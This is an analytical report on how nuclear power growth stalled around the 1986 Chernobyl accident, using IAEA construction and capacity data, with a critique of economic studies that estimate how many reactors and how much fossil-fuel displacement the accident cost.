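# The slowdown of nuclear power after Chernobyl: what it meant for fossil fuels, and what extrapolating the earlier growth implies

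## How nuclear power grew and when it stalled

Nuclear power, which is electricity generated with the heat from splitting uranium atoms, first supplied public grids in the mid-1950s. It grew fast in the 1970s and 1980s, then almost stopped growing. The standard record comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for civil nuclear energy. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), the world's operating reactors had a total capacity of about 1 gigawatt (GW) in 1960, 112 GW in 1978, 305 GW in 1988 and 377 GW at the end of 2024. Demand for electricity kept rising after 1988, and coal and gas power stations met most of the increase.

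The growth of nuclear power stalled within a few years of the April 1986 accident at the Chernobyl plant, in what was then Soviet Ukraine. One way to estimate the accident's effect on fossil fuel use is to attribute the stall to it, extrapolate the earlier growth, and calculate how much coal and gas the missing reactors would have replaced. How well this works depends first on when the growth ended, which varies with the measure used. The number of reactors in operation was rising at close to its fastest rate ever when the accident happened, but annual construction starts had peaked a decade earlier.

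### What a reactor supplies

A power reactor produces heat through a chain reaction in the uranium in its core. The heat turns water into steam, which drives a turbine and generator much as in a coal-fired station. About a third of the heat becomes electricity. Flamanville-3, the newest reactor in France, produces 4,300 megawatts of heat and delivers 1,620 megawatts of electricity, or about 38%, which is fairly good. A nuclear plant may have several reactors, each a separate generating unit; Chernobyl had four.

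Capacity is the most power a reactor can deliver at one moment, measured here in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, and a large reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW. Output is the electricity generated over a period, usually a year, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW reactor that ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would produce 8.76 TWh, but few do, because reactors stop for refuelling and repairs. The capacity factor is the actual output as a percentage of that maximum. The world average in 2025 was 83.7%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), a yearly review by the industry's trade body. At that rate, 1 GW yields roughly 7.3 TWh a year. By the IAEA's conversion, an average coal-fired station would burn about 2.9 million tonnes of coal to produce as much.

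In the late 2010s nuclear power supplied about a tenth of the world's electricity but only about 4.4% of its commercial primary energy, a figure given in NucNet's *Report points to steady decrease in nuclear reactors under construction*. Primary energy is all the energy taken from nature, including the oil that moves cars and ships and the gas that heats houses and furnaces. Reactors compete directly with coal and gas in power stations, but they reduce petrol use only if cars run on electricity.

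A utility first orders a reactor from a supplier and applies to the national regulator for a licence. The IAEA dates the start of construction from the first major pour of concrete, usually for the base of the reactor building. Once the reactor is built, the operators load fuel, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid, typically five to twelve years after the first concrete. The IAEA counts the reactor as operating from the day of grid connection. Utilities can abandon a project at any stage, and many did so in the 1970s and 1980s.

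### The accident of April 1986

On 26 April 1986 the operators of Chernobyl's unit 4 were running a low-power test to see whether the turbine, as it slowed down after a loss of outside electricity, could briefly drive the cooling pumps. The reactor, a Soviet type that used water for cooling and graphite to sustain the chain reaction, could become unstable at low power, and the crew had disabled some of its safety systems. Its power surged within seconds. Explosions tore open the reactor and its building, and the fire that followed lasted about ten days. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people, mostly firemen and plant staff, died of radiation sickness within months. The Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. Char and Csik (1987), two IAEA officials, judged in their survey *Nuclear power development*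 that the accident had badly shaken the foundations of the nuclear option. Nuclear power had already suffered a setback in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, though it released very little radioactivity.

### Capacity, output and share

In 1954 only one reactor in the world supplied a grid, a 5 MW Soviet unit. By 1960 there were 15, in France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, with a combined capacity of barely 1 GW. According to Char and Csik, utilities began to order reactors routinely in the mid-1960s, and the oil price rises of the 1970s gave planners another reason to want them. Operating capacity passed 100 GW in 1978 and 300 GW in 1988. It grew by an average of 19 GW a year from the end of 1978 to the end of 1988, and by an average of 2 GW a year from 1988 to 2024.

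| Year | Capacity (GW) | Output (TWh) | Share of world electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 1.1 | – | – |
| 1970 | 17.6 | – | – |
| 1978 | 111.7 | – | – |
| 1985 | 245.8 | about 1,400 | about 15% |
| 1988 | 305.2 | – | – |
| 1995 | 341.4 | 2,191 | about 17% |
| 2006 | 369.5 | 2,661 | – |
| 2018 | 374.1 | 2,563 | about 10% |
| 2024 | 377.0 | 2,618 | 8.7% |
| 2025 | 400 (operable) | 2,702 | 9% |

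The capacities up to 2024 and most of the outputs come from the IAEA. The 1985 output is from its *Nuclear Power, Tomorrow and Yesterday* (2009), and the 2006 and 2018 outputs are from its *Trend in Electricity Supplied*. The 2018 share appears in a summary by the campaign group WISE International, and the 2024 share is an IAEA figure that the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, JAIF (2026), reprints. The 2025 row and the 1995 share come from the World Nuclear Association.

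The last row comes from a slightly different series, and the apparent jump from 377 to 400 GW is mostly due to a difference in definition. The World Nuclear Association counts every reactor that is licensed to run, while the IAEA excludes those in long suspension. At the end of 2024, the suspended reactors came to 19.7 GW, nearly all of it in Japan. Including them brings the IAEA's total to 397 GW, compared with the association's 398 GW for the same date.

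Output figures also differ between sources, so comparing 2006 in one series with 2024 in another can show growth or decline that didn't happen. The IAEA's total for 2024 leaves out Ukraine, which has not reported operating data since 2022, and the World Nuclear Association gives 2,667 TWh for that year. The International Energy Agency, a separate body that advises governments on energy, gives 2,817 TWh for 2024 and 2,850 TWh for 2025, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026). Most of that difference is probably because the IAEA deducts the electricity that plants use themselves. Another count gives 2,762 TWh for 2006 and 2,778 TWh for 2024. Within a single series, output in those two years was nearly the same.

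Output kept growing for longer than capacity. Between 1995 and 2006 it rose by 21% while capacity rose by 8%, because operators learned to keep their reactors running more of the time. Dividing output by capacity gives an average capacity factor of a little under 70% in 1985, about 73% in 1995 and 82% in 2006. The gain was worth dozens of new reactors, but it could not be repeated, because a fleet already running at 82% has little room to improve. Because output kept growing, the stall appears in the 2000s on a chart of output, well over a decade later than on a chart of capacity.

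Since then the total has changed little, although many of the reactors have been replaced. From 2005 to 2024 owners retired 106 reactors and started up 102, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*, and capacity grew by about 21 GW because the new units were larger. The one sharp drop came in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami in March led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The IAEA's total for operating capacity fell from 371 GW to 351 GW that year. Japan's reactors produced 280 TWh in 2010 and 4 TWh in 2015.

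Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen by nearly half, even though reactors produced more electricity in 2025 than in any year before. The share fell because nuclear output grew by only about a quarter between 1995 and 2025, while total electricity supply grew to well over twice its 1995 level. This share is a better guide to what happened with fossil fuels than either total.

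### Building starts fell first

Utilities and governments decide to build reactors long before the reactors add to operating capacity, so construction starts better show when they stopped choosing nuclear power. The averages below come from the IAEA's yearly figures.

| Period | Construction starts (GW a year) | Grid connections (GW a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966–70 | 17.0 | 2.4 |
| 1971–75 | 26.0 | 11.3 |
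| 1976–80 | 25.5 | 13.0 |
| 1981–85 | 14.7 | 23.4 |
| 1986–90 | 6.7 | 16.8 |
| 1991–95 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 1996–2000 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 2001–05 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 2006–10 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| 2011–15 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 2016–20 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 2021–24 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

In 1976, builders poured the first concrete for 43 reactors with a combined capacity of 41.8 GW, more than in any year before or since. In 1977, two years before Three Mile Island and nine before Chernobyl, construction starts fell by almost half, to 23 reactors with 21.8 GW. Starts stayed at around 20 GW a year until 1980, then fell to between 11 and 19 GW a year in the first half of the 1980s.

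Char and Csik's 1987 version of the same series puts the peak in construction starts in 1975, with 40 reactors and 38.0 GW, because it leaves out every reactor whose builders had cancelled or suspended work by 1987. For 1976, the peak year in the current table, it lists only 29 reactors rather than 43, which suggests that builders had abandoned or shelved about a third of that year's projects. The omissions also lower average starts for 1981 to 1985, just before Chernobyl, to 12.9 GW a year, compared with 14.7 GW in the current table. Utilities were connecting reactors at a record pace in 1984 and 1985, with nearly 32 GW each year by the old count and 31 GW by the new, more than twice the capacity the industry was starting to build each year.

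Even without the Chernobyl accident, new reactors could not have kept connecting to the grid at the rate of 1984 and 1985. If utilities had continued to start construction on 13 to 15 GW a year, annual connections would have fallen to that level or below by the early 1990s, roughly half the earlier rate.

The boom in reactor construction was over long before the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and what remained of it then shrank to very little. Annual construction starts fell from 41.8 GW in 1976 to 15.3 GW in 1985, and then to 3.3 GW in 1990. The fall was larger in gigawatts before the accident but larger in percentage terms after it, at 63% over the nine years to 1985 and 79% over the next five. Starts averaged 6.7 GW a year in the second half of the 1980s and 2.0 GW a year in the five years after that. No construction of a power reactor began anywhere in the world in 1995.

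Construction starts dipped in 1986, partly recovered in 1987 and then declined year after year, so 1986 alone is a poor guide to the trend. The current IAEA table lists eight starts for 1986 and 13 for 1987. Char and Csik, using earlier data, found 13 starts in 1985 but only one in 1986, Ikata-3 in Japan, which made it look as if the accident had halted new construction. One reactor missing from their count is Khmelnitski-3 in Ukraine, which the IAEA now dates to March 1986, a month before the accident. News of Soviet projects probably reached the agency late.

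Construction starts can fall quickly after an accident. They fell from 16 in 2010 to four in 2011, the year of Fukushima. The drop from 19 in 1985 to eight in 1986 could also be a reaction to an accident, in this case Chernobyl, but yearly numbers this small vary widely even without one. Starts went from 37 in 1968 to 13 in 1969 and back to 37 in 1970.

### The delay between a start and a connection

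Grid connections reached their record nine years after construction starts did, mostly because reactors take so long to build. According to the IAEA, construction of St Alban-1 in France began in January 1979, and the reactor was connected to the grid in August 1985. Construction of Doel-4 and Tihange-3 in Belgium, both connected in 1985, began in late 1978. Pickering-7 in Canada took from March 1976 to November 1984. These cases are fairly ordinary. Most of the reactors that utilities connected in 1985 resulted from decisions made in the 1970s, before Three Mile Island, when expectations of electricity demand were very different.

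Construction times varied widely. The median time from first concrete to grid connection was 82 months (just under seven years) for reactors connected between 1991 and 1995, and 121 months (just over ten years) for those connected in the next five years. Brazil's Angra-2, begun in 1976, was connected in 2000, and Argentina's Atucha-2, begun in 1981, was connected in 2014. Slovakia's Mochovce-4, begun in January 1987, first delivered electricity nearly forty years later, on 15 October 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*.

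The fall in reactor connections in the late 1980s can be explained by the earlier drop in construction starts, without Chernobyl. Starts averaged 32.0 GW a year in 1973–77 and 19.8 GW in 1978–82, a fall of 38%. On the rough assumption of a typical eight-year delay, the matching periods for connections are 1981–85 and 1986–90. Connections averaged 23.4 GW a year in the first period and 16.8 GW in the second, a fall of 28%, which is if anything milder than the drop in starts would suggest.

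Construction starts averaged 11.5 GW a year in 1983–87, but grid connections eight years later, in the early 1990s, averaged only 5.1 GW a year. That is 44% of the starts, compared with 73% and 85% for the two earlier periods. Many of the reactors begun in the mid-1980s reached the grid late or not at all. Char and Csik report that 133 reactors totalling 118 GW were under construction at the end of 1986, and they saw every reason to expect that these would be finished. Utilities connected 82 GW over the next nine years. Even if all of that came from the reactors under construction in 1986, some 36 GW of their capacity was still not connected by the end of 1995. Khmelnitski-3 and Khmelnitski-4 are still on the IAEA's list of reactors under construction.

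This alone does not show that Chernobyl was the cause, because the Soviet Union fell apart in the same years and many of the unfinished reactors stood on its territory or that of its allies. But it does suggest that the accident could have delayed projects, led to their being abandoned halfway, or prevented others from starting. The grid connections of the late 1980s would not reveal such an effect, since hardly any project stopped in the first year or so. Char and Csik counted three that did, one in the Philippines and two in the United States, and 15 of the 23 grid connections they recorded for 1986 came after April.

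### Why the curve of operating reactors bends so sharply

The history of nuclear power is usually shown as a graph of operating capacity, which rises steeply through the early 1980s and then abruptly levels off for many years. Marking April 1986 on the graph makes Chernobyl seem the obvious cause.

Nuclear capacity at the end of a year equals capacity at the end of the previous year, plus new connections to the grid, minus closures. Owners closed few reactors in the 1980s, so capacity grew at nearly the rate of new connections, which depended on construction starts six to ten years earlier. Because of this delay, capacity keeps growing for years after starts fall, and it may grow faster than before, as it did in 1984.

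Operating nuclear capacity grew by 30.7 GW in 1984, 27.3 GW in 1985, 26.3 GW in 1986 and 23.7 GW in 1987, but by only 9.4 GW in 1988, 6.7 GW in 1989 and 3.7 GW in 1991. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 happened shortly before this slowdown, but too late to cause it unless the accident stopped work on half-built reactors. Almost no reactor that could have been connected in 1988 would have been started after the accident, so discouraging new projects would have slowed growth only in the 1990s.

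Measures of nuclear growth peaked at different times, in the order that the delay would suggest. Construction starts peaked in 1976, the number of reactors under construction in 1979 (by WISE International's summary), and grid connections in 1984 and 1985. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked in 1996, and the number of operating reactors in 2005, by the IAEA's current count. The end of nuclear growth can therefore be dated anywhere within a span of about thirty years, depending on the measure. Starts are the best of these measures for studying why utilities and governments turned away from reactors, because they are closest to the decision. They still lag it somewhat, since reactors were ordered before construction started, and a utility that had lost interest might never start building a reactor it had ordered. Ten years after the accident, the IAEA (1996) wrote in its Bulletin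 that growth had slowed markedly over two decades, which puts the beginning of the slowdown in the mid-1970s.

### Where building happens now

Reactor construction revived after 2005, and most of the resulting reactors are in Asia. In the decade to the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, utilities worldwide connected 72.5 GW, including 54.3 GW in Asia, of which 39.0 GW was in China. China's nuclear capacity grew from about 2 GW in 1995 to 10 GW in 2010 and 55 GW at the end of 2024. Outside China, operating capacity fell from 361 GW in 2010 to 322 GW in 2024, about what the whole world had in 1991. Suspended Japanese reactors account for about half of that decline. Some of them may return to service, and Japan restarted two in 2024.

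China's reactors generated 448 TWh in 2025, and the country had 64 GW of operable nuclear capacity in 2026, with another 37 reactors, about 42 GW, under construction, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. That is roughly half of the nuclear capacity under construction worldwide. China builds reactors faster than any other country, but it builds other power stations even faster, and nuclear power supplied only 5% of its electricity.

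Builders began 11 reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. In the IAEA's series, only 2009 and 2010 have had more starts since 1987. The World Nuclear Association counts three reactors connected to the grid in 2025. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (2026), from the independent World Nuclear Industry Status Report, counts four, the fewest since 2017, with a capacity of 4.4 GW, and seven closures totaling 2.8 GW. It also found reactors under construction in 11 countries at the start of 2026, down from 16 two years earlier. By mid-October 2026, utilities had connected at least six more reactors, five in China and the long-awaited Mochovce-4.

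Several countries with no operating reactor are building or planning them. JAIF lists four units under construction in Egypt, four in Turkey and two in Bangladesh, and plans for others in Poland, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. In the United States, executive orders of May 2025 set a goal of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present level. The trade magazine OGN reports that technology companies there have signed contracts to keep old reactors running or restart them, including a Microsoft contract for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

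In the broadest of these ambitions, 38 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. If every government met its national target and the present reactors kept running, capacity would reach 1,457 GW, more than the pledge requires, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025*, but about 550 GW of that is not tied to a specific project. Much of the existing fleet will also need to be replaced or have its life extended well before 2050, because about two-thirds of today's capacity has run for more than 30 years, a legacy of the 1970s building boom.

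The World Nuclear Association estimates that to triple nuclear capacity, construction starts would have to rise to around six times the current rate by the mid-2030s. Construction began on 11 reactors in 2025, with a combined capacity of 12.0 GW, according to RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*. Six times that would be 72 GW a year, compared with 41.8 GW in 1976, the record year for construction starts.

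## Studies of how much Chernobyl changed nuclear construction

The dates of construction starts and grid connections limit how much of the slowdown Chernobyl can explain, but they don't show how large the accident's effect was. Estimates by several economists and political scientists range from almost no effect to a fall of more than 90%. The results differ partly because the studies measure different things, such as operating reactors, construction starts or the number of countries building a first reactor. The studies also assume different things about what would have happened after 1986 without the accident.

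### Operating reactors before and after 1986

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, make the strongest recent case that Chernobyl caused the stall. The three economists, who labelled their paper preliminary in July 2024, used IAEA data on 34 countries that have built nuclear plants. For each country and year they took the change in the number of operating reactors and estimated this equation:

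y = β × Post + γ + controls + error

Here y is the yearly change in the number of reactors, and Post is a dummy variable equal to 0 before the accident and 1 after it. The country fixed effect γ is a separate constant for each country, which allows for some countries always having built more than others. The coefficient β is the average change in yearly growth after Chernobyl.

| β, in reactors per country per year | No controls | Controlling for income per head | Controlling for country trends |
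| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 34 countries | −0.301 | −0.683 | −0.609 |
| 15 democracies | −0.696 | −1.189 | −1.006 |
| 19 other countries | 0.012 | −0.277 | −0.295 |

The coefficient of −0.301 means that after Chernobyl the average country's fleet grew by 0.3 fewer reactors a year, or about one fewer every three years. Over 34 countries that comes to about ten reactors a year. The 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 account for the whole drop, since 15 × 0.696 is also about ten, and without controls growth in the other 19 hardly changed. Every coefficient in the table except 0.012 is statistically significant by the usual tests.

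The estimate β = −0.301 accurately describes the collapse in growth after the accident. Because every country in that regression has the same 64 years of data, β is just average growth after the accident minus average growth before it.

Adding controls roughly doubles the estimate, but the larger estimate relies on extrapolation. In the version with income, a doubling of income per head is associated with about 0.3 more reactors a year in each country. Incomes kept rising after 1986, so the comparison is with a world in which reactor building would have sped up. Country trends have a similar effect, because y is a rate of growth and a rising trend in y means that the number of reactors grows faster and faster. With these controls, the estimated worldwide shortfall is 21 to 23 reactors a year. Builders had started only 19 reactors in 1985, too few to sustain the growth this comparison assumes.

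### What the comparison leaves in

Makarin and colleagues say their basic regression includes year effects (a separate constant for each year), but their equation and table have only country effects. With year effects, β could not be estimated, because Post has the same value in every country in any given year. Without them, β includes the effect of every lasting change since the mid-1980s that affected reactor growth, including the fall in oil prices in 1986, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the shutdowns after Fukushima.

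The shortfall of ten reactors a year also partly reflects the age of the fleet. Owners closed 106 reactors between 2005 and 2024, or nearly three a year when spread over the whole period since the accident. Some of those closures had political causes, but utilities built most of the fleet in the 1970s and 1980s, so it would have begun to retire around then anyway.

The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each coefficient, are probably too small. Makarin and colleagues cluster them by country, which allows for errors that persist within a country but treats the 34 countries as independent evidence. All 34 went through the same events in 1986, so the study really has only one before-and-after comparison.

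Average annual construction starts fell by 10.8 GW from 1976–80 to 1981–85, and by 8.0 GW from 1981–85 to 1986–90. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show a larger drop at 1981 than at 1986. Three Mile Island may have contributed to the earlier drop, but starts had already halved in 1977.

Comparing democracies with other countries does not solve the problem, because a worldwide shock could have reduced construction by more reactors in the democracies, which had larger programmes. The gap between the two groups is about 0.7 reactors per country a year without controls, measured in reactors rather than percentages. In 1985 the democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, or nearly 20 each, against fewer than four each in the other countries. If every country had cut its programme by the same proportion, the drop would look about five times as large in the democracies. The estimate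 of zero for the other countries is also an average of very different histories. Growth stopped in the Soviet bloc, while China and South Korea, also in this group, went on to build dozens of reactors.

Makarin and colleagues describe the decline as immediate, and their chart of yearly growth shows a sharp break at 1986. Given how long reactors take to build, the accident could have had such a quick effect only on reactors already under construction.

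An abstract of an earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. The evidence on delays is mixed. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) cites a previous study that found no significant effect of Chernobyl or Three Mile Island on construction times, but its own results, which use detailed IAEA data on reactor designs, contradict that finding. Benson mainly studies political decentralisation. Reactors take about 9.5% longer to build where regional governments have one standard deviation more power, which is eight months for a typical 1 GW reactor. Even that result disappears when Benson compares only reactors of the same model. An eight-month delay would push some connections into the following year, but it is far too short to explain a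 stall of decades.

### Construction starts

Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, used construction starts instead, for 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She regressed the logarithm of the capacity each country began building in a year on its starts and primary energy consumption in the previous year. She included dummy variables for Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and a little-known 1969 accident at Lucens, Switzerland.

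The coefficient for Chernobyl was −0.82. When she added a time trend, which allows construction starts to decline steadily for other reasons, it shrank to −0.54 but remained highly significant. Three Mile Island had no detectable worldwide effect in either version. In a third version, with a separate constant for each year, the constants seem to begin falling in 1976–77 and stay negative from 1986 on. This pattern is consistent with a decline that had already begun and that the accident made worse.

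Because the coefficient of −0.82 applies to logarithms, it implies an immediate fall of 56% (e to the power −0.82 is 0.44). Csereklyei incorrectly interprets it as meaning that there would have been 82% more new capacity without Chernobyl. With the time trend, the immediate fall is 42%. Each year's starts also depend partly on the previous year's, so a lasting effect builds up to about 73% without the trend and 54% with it.

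Even these percentages are rough. In most years most countries began no reactor, and zero has no logarithm, so Csereklyei added 1 megawatt to every figure. The coefficient therefore depends heavily on whether a country started any reactor at all. Going from one 1,000 MW reactor to none lowers the logarithm by 6.9, so a coefficient of −0.82 is equivalent to each country starting one fewer reactor about every eight years. Over 31 countries this is three or four fewer reactors a year, well under half of the ten a year in Makarin and colleagues' simplest regression. However, this conversion undercounts the drop in countries that had been starting several reactors at once.

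Her method of choosing how long each accident's effect lasted also makes the result look stronger than it is. She let the duration vary by country, ran a regression for every combination (30,504 per country), and kept the one that fitted best. She then used those durations in the main regression on the same data, which makes an effect easier to find. However, she treated Three Mile Island the same way and found no worldwide effect. The Chernobyl effect also held up, with a coefficient of −0.87, when she added inflation and interest rates, although many countries lacked the data for that test.

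The results for single countries are much less reliable. The negative effect lasts to the end of the data in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, and ends in 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea. But France got 65–70% of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s and had spare capacity, so Csereklyei doubts that Chernobyl was the main reason there. Her regression links Finland's decline to Three Mile Island, although she lists the Finnish decision to halt construction among the responses to Chernobyl. For Russia, the best fit is a large increase in starts that lasts only through 1986. Her energy data for Russia and Ukraine begin in 1985, so she has almost no data from before the accident for the countries where it mattered most. She found no relation between a capital's distance from Chernobyl and how long the effect lasted.

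### The claim that countries became 90% less likely to build

CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) gives a much larger figure. This think-tank commentary on artificial intelligence policy, which Just Security published in full, states that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl, and that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide.

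*Splitting Atoms* (2011), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, analysed reactor construction in 123 countries between 1965 and 2000. It found that major accidents made countries substantially less likely to build reactors, especially democracies and countries new to nuclear power. According to Csereklyei's summary, Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the chance that something happens, and both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had significant effects.

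If the 90% does come from such a model, it is the reduction in the chance that a country starts building a reactor in a given year. A drop from 10% to 1%, for example, is a 90% reduction. This figure can't be used to work out how many reactors the accident prevented, because a country that starts one reactor counts the same as one that starts six.

Both figures are too high as estimates of lost construction. Construction starts worldwide averaged 20.8 GW a year in 1966–85 and 4.0 GW a year in 1986–2000, a fall of 81%. A 90% effect from Chernobyl alone would be larger than the whole decline, part of which came before the accident. After Three Mile Island, starts fell from 25.5 GW a year in 1976–80 to 14.7 GW a year in 1981–85, a fall of 42%, not 72%.

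In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, Fuhrmann was cautious about applying his findings to it. In *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann 2011), he described a database of nearly 75 accidents, many of them obscure, and thought it premature to conclude that Fukushima would substantially curtail nuclear power.

Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about countries new to nuclear power. They studied when countries connected their first sizeable reactor, in a sample of 79 that had a large enough grid and had at some point expressed interest in nuclear power. Growth in electricity demand, the size of the economy, dependence on imported energy and closeness to a major supplier explained most of the timing between 1950 and 2018, and accidents played only a minor role. Only three countries (China, Pakistan and Romania) connected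 a first sizeable reactor between 1990 and 2010. Brutschin and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of countries that had both fast-growing demand and the means to build.

Their test would probably miss a lasting effect, however. They counted an accident as affecting only the year it happened and the next two, but their main outcome, grid connection, comes many years after the decision to build. They also checked the results against construction starts, but if a government had lost interest in reactors for twenty years after Chernobyl, they would still have counted it as affected for only three. They also left out the expansion of existing programmes, which made up most of the boom.

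### The United States and Three Mile Island

The United States had 90 operating reactors in 1985, more than twice as many as any other country, so the world total depends a good deal on what happened there. On Makarin and colleagues' chart, the American total climbs through the early 1980s, with no apparent slowdown after Three Mile Island, and stops growing after Chernobyl. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about their paper, concludes from this that Chernobyl ended American nuclear construction.

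The chart counts operating reactors, though, and in the 1980s American utilities were finishing projects from the 1970s. Csereklyei notes that no new construction began in the United States for about thirty years after Three Mile Island. Her regression finds a very large American effect for that accident (−7.72) and none for Chernobyl (0.05), because there were no new American starts left for Chernobyl to prevent.

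Three Mile Island also gets too much of the blame. Hultman and Koomey, in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and they point to economic troubles that the industry already had. A regression with a dummy variable covering 1979 to 2009 will attribute the continuation of those troubles to the accident.

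Chernobyl could still have mattered in America by hindering unfinished reactors or discouraging a later revival. But no revival was in sight in 1986, and nearly two-thirds of Americans already opposed expanding nuclear power by 1984, according to CNAS. Makarin and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate the pre-1986 growth in operating reactors and estimate that the United States had 173 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl.

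### Fossil fuel interests after the accident

To explain why growth fell most in democracies, Makarin and colleagues propose that fossil fuel interests used the public's fear of reactors to turn politicians against nuclear power, a competitor. They spend most of their paper testing this idea in the United States and Britain.

For the United States, the researchers matched donations from fossil fuel companies with the votes of members of Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. Before Chernobyl, a member who received more of this money was no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, the same member was more likely to vote against it as donations rose. The shift was largest in close votes and on 37 bills that the researchers judged directly relevant to nuclear investment.

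Fossil fuel companies also increased their donations relative to other companies, by about 41% in the 1986 election cycle and 49% over the following decade. Those increases are only weakly statistically significant. They came mainly from more companies donating, since the companies that donated did not clearly give more.

The newspaper evidence covers October 1985 to July 1986. Newspapers with twice the share of fossil fuel advertising before the accident published roughly a fifth more anti-nuclear articles after it. Fossil fuel companies did not buy extra advertising space. Makarin and colleagues suspect that publishers were protecting a source of income, which is plausible but hard to prove from the number of articles.

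In Britain, miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament (MPs). From 1983 to 1989 the average MP gave 0.021 anti-nuclear speeches a month. After Chernobyl, the gap between the miners' MPs and others grew by 0.128 speeches a month. The miners' MPs didn't speak more about health or hospitals, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar change, so a general concern for public safety is an unlikely reason. But the gap didn't widen until 1987, as a general election approached, and 43% of the anti-nuclear speeches mention coal while 10% mention Chernobyl. The miners had reason to oppose nuclear power even without the accident, because they had lost a year-long strike in 1985 to a government that saw it as a way to need less coal.

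Qian's 2023 abstract also reports that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. That fits the lobbying explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that countries with plenty of their own coal and gas had less reason to pay for reactors.

Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that coal, oil and gas interests took advantage of Chernobyl. They are much weaker evidence about how many reactors were lost, because the researchers don't trace any cancelled reactor to a vote or a speech. American utilities had stopped beginning new reactors before those votes, and Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power.

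### Italy, the Nordic countries and the Soviet bloc

Italy is the most direct case of the accident ending a national programme. A 1987 referendum led the country to phase out its existing plants and prohibit new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Italy had only a handful of reactors, so this accounts for little of the world total. The case also shows how poorly a regression can capture a single country. Csereklyei's coefficient for Chernobyl in Italy is a statistically insignificant −0.14, because Italy seldom started reactors before 1986 and so had few starts to lose.

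Elsewhere in western Europe, public opinion changed faster than policy. In a Finnish survey that Makarin and colleagues cite, favourable opinions of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% after the accident, while unfavourable ones rose from 32% to 44%. Finland halted construction until 2005. Support also fell sharply in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but Germany decided on a phase-out only in 2000 and Belgium only in 2003.

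The clearest evidence that the accident itself changed people's minds comes from Sweden. Rain deposited the fallout unevenly, so some municipalities received far more than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, compared measurements of caesium in the ground with election results. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, he found that voters in high-fallout areas were more likely to choose the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Opposition to nuclear energy also grew in those areas. Yet, as Csereklyei recounts, the Swedish government did not speed up the phase-out it had adopted after Three Mile Island, and about two-thirds of the country's reactors were still running in 2010.

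The largest losses in gigawatts were probably in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, where many of the reactors under construction in 1986 stood unfinished for years. Poland abandoned its half-built Żarnowiec plant in 1990, and the Ukrainian parliament banned new reactors that year. Russia started building reactors again in 2006, according to Csereklyei.

The accident's effect on construction is hard to separate from that of the Soviet collapse. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes the huge Ukrainian anti-nuclear protests of 1989 as closely tied to anti-Soviet feeling. After independence the movement declined, people worried about finding food, and the new country badly needed the electricity from its reactors. Parliament lifted the ban in 1993. By then there was little money for construction, and energy demand was falling. Primary energy consumption in the former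 Eastern bloc peaked around 1990 and by 2010 had dropped to the level of the 1970s. Chernobyl probably did stop construction of reactors there, but work on many of them would have stopped a few years later without it.

### How large the effect could be

Builders began about 70 GW of reactors worldwide from 1986 to 2005, before starts picked up again. To make the estimates easier to compare, the table shows how many gigawatts they would have begun in that period without Chernobyl, under different assumptions.

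| Assumption | Starts without Chernobyl, 1986–2005 (GW) | Lost to Chernobyl (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starts keep falling as fast as in the early 1980s | 89 | 20 |
| Chernobyl cut starts by 54% (Csereklyei, with time trend) | 152 | 82 |
| Chernobyl cut starts by 73% (Csereklyei, without time trend) | 255 | 186 |
| Starts stay at the 1981–85 rate | 294 | 225 |
| Chernobyl cut starts by 90% | 695 | 625 |

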